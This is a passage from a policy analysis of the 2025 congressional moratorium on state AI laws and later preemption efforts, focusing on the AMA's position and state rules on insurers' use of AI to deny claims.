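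The AMA could have made this point without defending state authority in general. It has since taken a position on what any state should allow, announcing a new policy in November 2026 that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of the moratorium argued that differing state laws would be hardest on small companies. In a June 27 letter to lawmakers, the U.S. Black Chambers (2025) and other business groups wrote that fragmented rules on privacy and cybersecurity had already burdened small businesses, and that a ten-year pause would prevent this with AI. A supporter quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Reconciliation bill would ban enforcement of state AI laws for 10 years* made a similar point about the cost of compliance and lawsuits for startups. Some state officials sympathized. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado invited Congress to preempt the field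 when he signed his state's AI law in 2024, according to the same article.

The laws in Carroll's presentation show how the problem could arise in health insurance. A small company that sells claims-review software in California, Maryland and Nebraska would have to learn three sets of rules on what the software may decide and what insurers must disclose. Large insurers already employ people to track such differences, but a startup may not.

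The National Artificial Intelligence Association, a trade group, made the argument closest to the AMA's position. In a statement to Congress before the House vote, the group described the moratorium as a step toward common federal rules, which would extend regulation to states that had none. It suggested Utah's law on disclosing the use of generative AI as a good starting point. It also wanted the moratorium to cover state privacy laws and the eventual federal law to be enforced by regulators, not through private lawsuits.

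In response to concerns about what would protect people during the moratorium, Alliance for the Future (2025), an advocacy group that lobbied for it, told the Senate that states could still enforce their existing "technology-neutral" laws. The bill's narrow exemption did not guarantee this.

### Where the AMA agreed and disagreed

Like the NAIA, the AMA wanted uniform rules. Madara complained that health care AI had no "clear and consistent" requirements. He and the NAIA disagreed mainly about timing. The NAIA was willing to suspend state laws first and get a federal law later, while Madara objected to suspending them with no federal guardrails.

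Whether the NAIA's order would have worked depends on what Congress did next, and on this point the AMA had the better argument. H.R. 1 did not require Congress to pass anything during the ten-year moratorium. Supporters of the NAIA's order could argue that a moratorium would force Congress to act, since it has less reason to while states are filling the gap. But companies that were content with no rules would have lost a strong reason to seek federal ones, because the state laws they disliked would already be suspended. If Congress did nothing, patients would be the ones harmed.

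The burden on insurers may also be smaller than you would expect from the number of laws. An insurer that had a qualified physician review each proposed denial, using the patient's own records, would satisfy much of what the five states in Carroll's presentation require. It would still have to follow different rules on disclosure, reporting and inspection.

A national rule would have a large advantage for patients because Congress can regulate self-funded employer plans and Medicare Advantage, and states mostly cannot. If Congress had enacted something like SB 1120 for all payers and preempted the state versions, it would have protected many more people than state law alone. The AMA could prefer that outcome without conceding anything to the industry.

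Its later statements are consistent with this. In October 2025 the AMA submitted a statement to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions for a hearing on AI. The AMA's own account, *4 crucial things for Capitol Hill to consider as health AI evolves* (Henry, 2025), reported in November that the statement called for a coordinated "whole-government approach". Henry added that "fragmented or duplicative rules would slow innovation and confuse clinicians."

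A supporter of preemption could quote that sentence against the AMA, although the surrounding passage is about federal bodies working together and does not mention state laws. The reasoning applies to states too, since a doctor who practices in two states could be just as confused by two legislatures as by two federal agencies. The AMA can answer that some confusion is better than no rules, but that argument holds only until Congress passes adequate rules.

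In April 2026 the AMA asked Congress to regulate chatbots used for mental health by requiring them to disclose that they are not human and prohibiting them from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions without appropriate regulatory review. By contrast, when the White House ordered officials in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, the AMA's *Dec. 19, 2025* (2025) described the order without taking a position on it.

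### The policies behind the letter

The condition in Madara's letter closely matches the AMA's main policy on health care AI, H-480.931, which the House of Delegates adopted in November 2024. The policy, which Tyroch's resolution reprints, calls for "clear national governance policies" and rejects voluntary compliance as insufficient. A ban on state laws without federal rules is hard to reconcile with this policy, but a ban accompanied by binding federal rules might be compatible with it, since the policy does not reserve AI regulation to the states.

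The AMA was already concerned about insurers in 2023, when it adopted a policy asking them to have a person examine a patient's records before denying care. Its announcement cited a ProPublica investigation, which found that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The AMA described the review process as using AI. Requiring a doctor to sign a denial may therefore achieve little unless the doctor also has to look at the records.

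Much of H-480.931's long section on payers goes further than SB 1120. Under the policy, a physician should review any automated recommendation to deny or limit care before the decision is final. The reviewer should be licensed in the patient's state and belong to the specialty that usually treats the condition. The patient's own doctor should be able to discuss the case with the reviewer before a denial. Payers should base decisions on the particular patient, not on "similar" ones. They should also audit their systems, cite peer-reviewed studies of the systems' accuracy, and publish their approval, denial and appeal rates.

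In the same section, the AMA asks insurance regulators to consider making payers report their use of these systems, and says payers must follow state as well as federal law. This gave Madara a basis in AMA policy for directly defending state insurance rules, although he does not use it in the passages O'Reilly quotes.

The subject had come up again at the AMA's annual meeting in June 2025, shortly before the letter, when delegates considered Resolution 226, "Regulations for Algorithmic-Based Health Insurance Utilization Review". The AMA's *Follow-Up on Implementation of Resolutions and Report Recommendations* (2026) records that they reaffirmed H-480.931 in place of the resolution's first request and adopted its second. They evidently thought existing policy already covered the first.

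In June 2026 the delegates went further, and the AMA now opposes using "autonomous or semiautonomous" AI as a substitute for physician review in coverage decisions. Insurers usually say that a person makes the final decision, but the word "semiautonomous" means the policy could apply where that person only approves what the software recommends. The AMA also wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic and data behind a denial made with AI. It wants audits every year and whenever an insurer significantly changes its model, the training data or the clinical guidelines.

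Some of the push for the 2026 policies came from Texas, which already had SB 815. That spring the Texas Medical Association adopted a policy against using AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing. According to Pierce, it then asked the Texas delegates to propose similar federal measures to the AMA.

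## The wider opposition, the Senate vote and later attempts at preemption

Opposition to the moratorium came from both parties and from many kinds of state officials. On June 3, 2025, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states asked Congress to reject the House version. According to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*, 130 were Republicans, 129 were Democrats and one was an independent. StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back federal proposal limit AI regulation* reported that they wanted to keep their power to protect residents from deepfake scams, discrimination by algorithms and job losses.

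Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Donald Trump's press secretary in his first term, led the governors. The 17 were a majority of Republican governors, which made it hard for Senator Cruz to present the moratorium as a defense against Democratic states.

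### The insurance commissioners' argument

Among the opponents, state insurance commissioners had the most direct interest in health insurance. Their association, the NAIC, warned the Senate that the House definitions would cover ordinary spreadsheets and databases that insurers use to set rates and process claims. Regulators could then lose the power to review those tools even where no AI was involved. In 2023 the commissioners had adopted a model bulletin that requires insurers to have a written program for governing their AI, and more than half of the states had since issued it or something similar. The commissioners asked the Senate to drop the moratorium or exempt insurance from it.

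In a footnote, the NAIC raised the possibility that the moratorium would not have applied to insurance. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal law does not override a state law enacted to regulate "the business of insurance" unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance. The moratorium covered AI in general, so a state law on how insurers use AI could have prevailed over it, a result lawyers call reverse preemption.

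If courts had accepted this argument, the House version would have weakened SB 1120 and SB 815 much less than its wording suggests, and California might have kept all of its rules on the software that reviewed the 60-year-old woman's nursing home request. But a court would first have had to agree that a rule about reviewing claims regulates the business of insurance, and the NAIC expected a period in which neither insurers nor regulators would know whether the states still had authority.

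The argument also fits the House version better than the Senate one, because a state that had agreed to pause its AI laws in exchange for broadband money could less easily complain that Congress had overridden them. The argument would not have protected California's law on AI-written messages from clinics, because that law does not regulate insurance.

### Who signed the coalition letters

Advocacy groups organized several joint letters to the Senate. In a June 25 letter, published as Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), the signers rejected any version of the moratorium. They argued that it would keep states from getting the information about AI systems needed to enforce even general laws, such as those on discrimination. SB 1120's inspection power is an example of how states can get such information. Without it, a regulator may never learn that the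 software treats some patients unfairly.

The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition with more than 240 member groups, sent another letter with over 50 signatures. The coalition was mainly concerned about discrimination, for example by facial recognition systems that misidentify Black people. It also warned that people would have no redress when an AI system "denies life-saving health care", a concern similar to Madara's point about payers.

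Neither the AMA nor any other physicians' society signed either letter. The health organizations on the Demand Progress letter were mostly unions, including National Nurses United and the National Union of Healthcare Workers. The National Health Law Program, which does legal advocacy for patients, signed both letters. Child safety groups sent their own letters in the last days of June, again without the AMA. An affiliate of the American Psychological Association signed one of them.

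The AMA opposed the moratorium without joining these coalitions. It wrote to the same Senate leaders in the same month, but under its own name and mostly about other issues. It may have stayed out because joining would have committed it to a stronger position than Madara had taken. Madara objected to a ban without federal rules, while the Demand Progress signers wanted states to keep their powers even if Congress passed federal protections.

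Other physicians' groups wrote to Congress about H.R. 1 in June without mentioning AI. In a June 11 letter to Senator Todd Young of Indiana, the Coalition of State Medical Associations (2025) objected to the bill's cuts to Medicaid and its limits on student loans. The associations of 45 states and the District of Columbia signed it. The "moratorium" they opposed was a ban on new provider taxes, which states charge hospitals and other providers to help pay for Medicaid. The California Medical Association signed the letter, although it had sponsored SB 1120 a year earlier.

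Twelve specialty societies and four state societies went further and opposed H.R. 1 as a whole in the Massachusetts Medical Society's *Physician letter to congressional leaders opposing H.R. 1*. The signers included the American College of Physicians and the American Academy of Family Physicians. Their three reasons concerned Medicaid, student loans and Medicare pay, not AI. The AMA's few sentences on AI were unusual compared with these letters. Organized medicine had a strong interest in state laws on insurers' software, but in June 2025 it was much more worried about coverage and money.

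### The compromise between Cruz and Blackburn

After the parliamentarian's ruling of June 27, Cruz needed to keep enough Republicans from voting to strike the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of four Republican senators who had opposed it openly from the start, according to Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. The moratorium threatened Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. The state's country music industry had campaigned for the act. Blackburn had also spent years trying to pass federal laws on children's safety online.

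Over the weekend of June 28, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on new terms:

- The pause would last five years instead of ten.
- States could still enforce certain laws, including those on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness.
- The exempt laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.
- The link to broadband funding would stay.

Opponents focused on the third term. A law written to restrict AI will always burden AI to some extent, so a company could have challenged in court almost any law the deal was supposed to save. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, expected enough litigation to create a new patchwork of rules. Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", after the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post.

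News reports mentioned no exemption for health insurance. If California had accepted the money, SB 1120 would have had to qualify under a broader category and pass the burden test. An insurer could have argued that the law failed that test because barring software from ever denying care removes much of the reason to buy it. Patients would have benefited mainly from the moratorium's earlier end date.

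Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. In an explanation reprinted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she said the language could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that she did not want to block state laws until Congress had passed federal ones on children's safety and privacy. On the night of June 30, she and Cantwell introduced an amendment to strike the whole provision, joined by Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican.

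Like Madara, Blackburn objected to suspending state laws before there were federal ones but did not rule out preemption later. Her concern was for children and musicians, and she did not mention patients or insurers.

### The vote of July 1

The Senate was holding a "vote-a-rama", the long series of amendment votes at the end of a reconciliation debate. Senate Daily Press' *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025), a log of the session, records Cruz's speech on AI at 4:04 a.m. Voting on Blackburn's amendment began at 4:09, and by 4:24 the Senate had adopted it 99 to 1.

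Cruz withdrew the compromise and voted to strike his own provision. He told the Senate that the deal would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Cruz blamed its failure on outside interests, including China, California Governor Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, pointed out that he did not mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had opposed it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who also opposed the bill as a whole, voted to keep the provision.

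The Senate passed H.R. 1 around noon by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day.

The moratorium was less unpopular than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said it had seemed likely to survive only hours earlier. The arithmetic supports his account. If only the four Republicans who had spoken out early were willing to join the 47 Democrats and independents, Blackburn's deal with Cruz would have left the opponents with 50 votes, and a tie defeats an amendment. Three other amendments failed 50 to 50 that night.

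The provision was probably lost once Blackburn changed her mind, so Republicans who had supported it had little reason to cast an unpopular vote for it. The final count is therefore poor evidence that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI, and later supporters of preemption had some grounds to think they could try again.

### Who got the credit

Most accounts credit conservatives with the moratorium's defeat. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*, an Associated Press story, describes a campaign of several weeks by Republican governors, state lawmakers, think tanks and activists. The activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's podcast and urged listeners to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for large technology companies. Davis also said he had texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium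 in 2024, thought Republican hostility to those companies had been decisive.

Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) put more weight on Blackburn's own motives, but also found that the split between Bannon's populists and the moratorium's supporters had weakened Cruz. The blog post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* repeated a claim that Bannon's show helped persuade Blackburn to leave the deal. The writer, who worried about other dangers of AI, concluded that those worries played essentially no part in the outcome.

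Hendrix listed consumer groups, unions, civil rights groups, religious organizations and state officials among the opponents. *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025) described how support for the moratorium declined among lawmakers, state officials and advocacy groups over seven weeks.

None of these accounts mentions the AMA. *OBBBA Update* (Norris, 2025) doesn't either, although Norris was writing for hospital executives and would have had more reason than the others to bring up physicians. Norris was mainly concerned that hospital systems would now have to follow different AI rules in each state.

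News coverage can miss private lobbying, so this does not prove that the AMA had no influence. A senator who was already doubtful may have noticed that doctors objected too. But there is no good evidence that the AMA helped defeat the moratorium, and the public evidence suggests that it did not. The AMA had asked its members to contact senators about Medicaid, and the senator whose decision mattered most gave reasons unrelated to health care.

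### The defense bill and the executive order

House Energy and Commerce chairman Brett Guthrie promised after the vote to keep working toward preemption. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November 2025 Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. They hoped to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense policy bill that Congress passes every year, which makes it a useful vehicle for proposals that might fail alone.

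In the summer, Trump had said nothing specific about the moratorium in public and was content with a bill that left it out. This time he openly backed the effort, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025).

Many of the same opponents objected again. On November 25, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). A letter from members of Congress made the same objection Madara had made in June, that Congress should not freeze state safeguards, "least of all when there are no meaningful federal protections in place" (Matsui, 2025, *Matsui Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order*). The defense bill that became law in December did not include the moratorium.

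By then, Trump had acted without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told officials to identify state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy and to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws could lose federal funding, including broadband money, which Cruz had tried to use as leverage in June.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade judges that a law is invalid, and the states can contest any loss of funds. Trump also asked for draft legislation to preempt state AI laws, because only Congress could preempt them generally. According to the AMA's summary of the order, that legislation would have to leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and the states' own use of AI. Health insurance was not among the subjects named, although others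 could be added.

The order posed a limited threat to the laws on AI denials. It focused particularly on state laws against algorithmic discrimination, on the theory that they make companies alter truthful outputs. SB 1120 has one such rule, a ban on using the software to discriminate unlawfully. Its central rule requires a clinician to make the decision, which does not change the software's output.

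The AMA described all this to its members on December 19 without objecting to any of it. A newsletter item is not a formal position, but the same issue told readers that the AMA opposed a proposed change to immigration rules, so it could have included an objection here too. The silence is hard to reconcile with the June letter, because Trump was trying to weaken state laws before Congress had passed any federal ones, which is what Madara had complained about. The AMA may have seen the order as less dangerous than a statute, or it may have wanted to avoid a dispute with an administration that sets Medicare payments. The newsletter does not give its reasons, and the AMA's position on the defense bill is also unclear.

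### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that combined preemption with federal rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their Great American AI Act would preempt state laws for three years and require audits twice a year of the leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

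The preemption is narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which covered any regulation of AI, including how people use it. The new bill covers state laws on the development of AI, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Most of SB 1120 would probably survive, because it governs how insurers use software. Its requirement that the software not rely solely on group data is the most open to challenge, because a vendor might have to redesign its model to comply and could argue that California was therefore regulating development. SB 815 would be safer, since it restricts who may make a decision and doesn't regulate the model's design.

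The draft comes closer than the moratorium did to meeting the AMA's condition, because it would create some federal guardrails. However, an audit of OpenAI would not settle whether a doctor must read a patient's records before an insurer turns the patient down. If the AMA wants federal rules specifically for health care AI, a general law on AI developers would not be enough. It is unclear whether the AMA has taken a position on the draft. It has continued to look to both levels of government on other questions. In November 2026, for example, it was seeking federal and state laws on physicians' liability when AI makes a mistake (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

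House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times, and a safety group quoted by Roll Call said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On June 16, 203 legislators from 42 states asked Congress to drop the preemption, according to State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort with Louis Blessing, a Republican state senator from Ohio.

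In December 2026 states could still enforce their AI laws unless a court had blocked them, and Congress had not passed a general preemption law. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections and will take over in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, did not expect this to end the patchwork of state laws but thought it could lead to a federal standard. Any bill the current Congress leaves unfinished will lapse when the new one begins, so supporters of preemption will have to start again.
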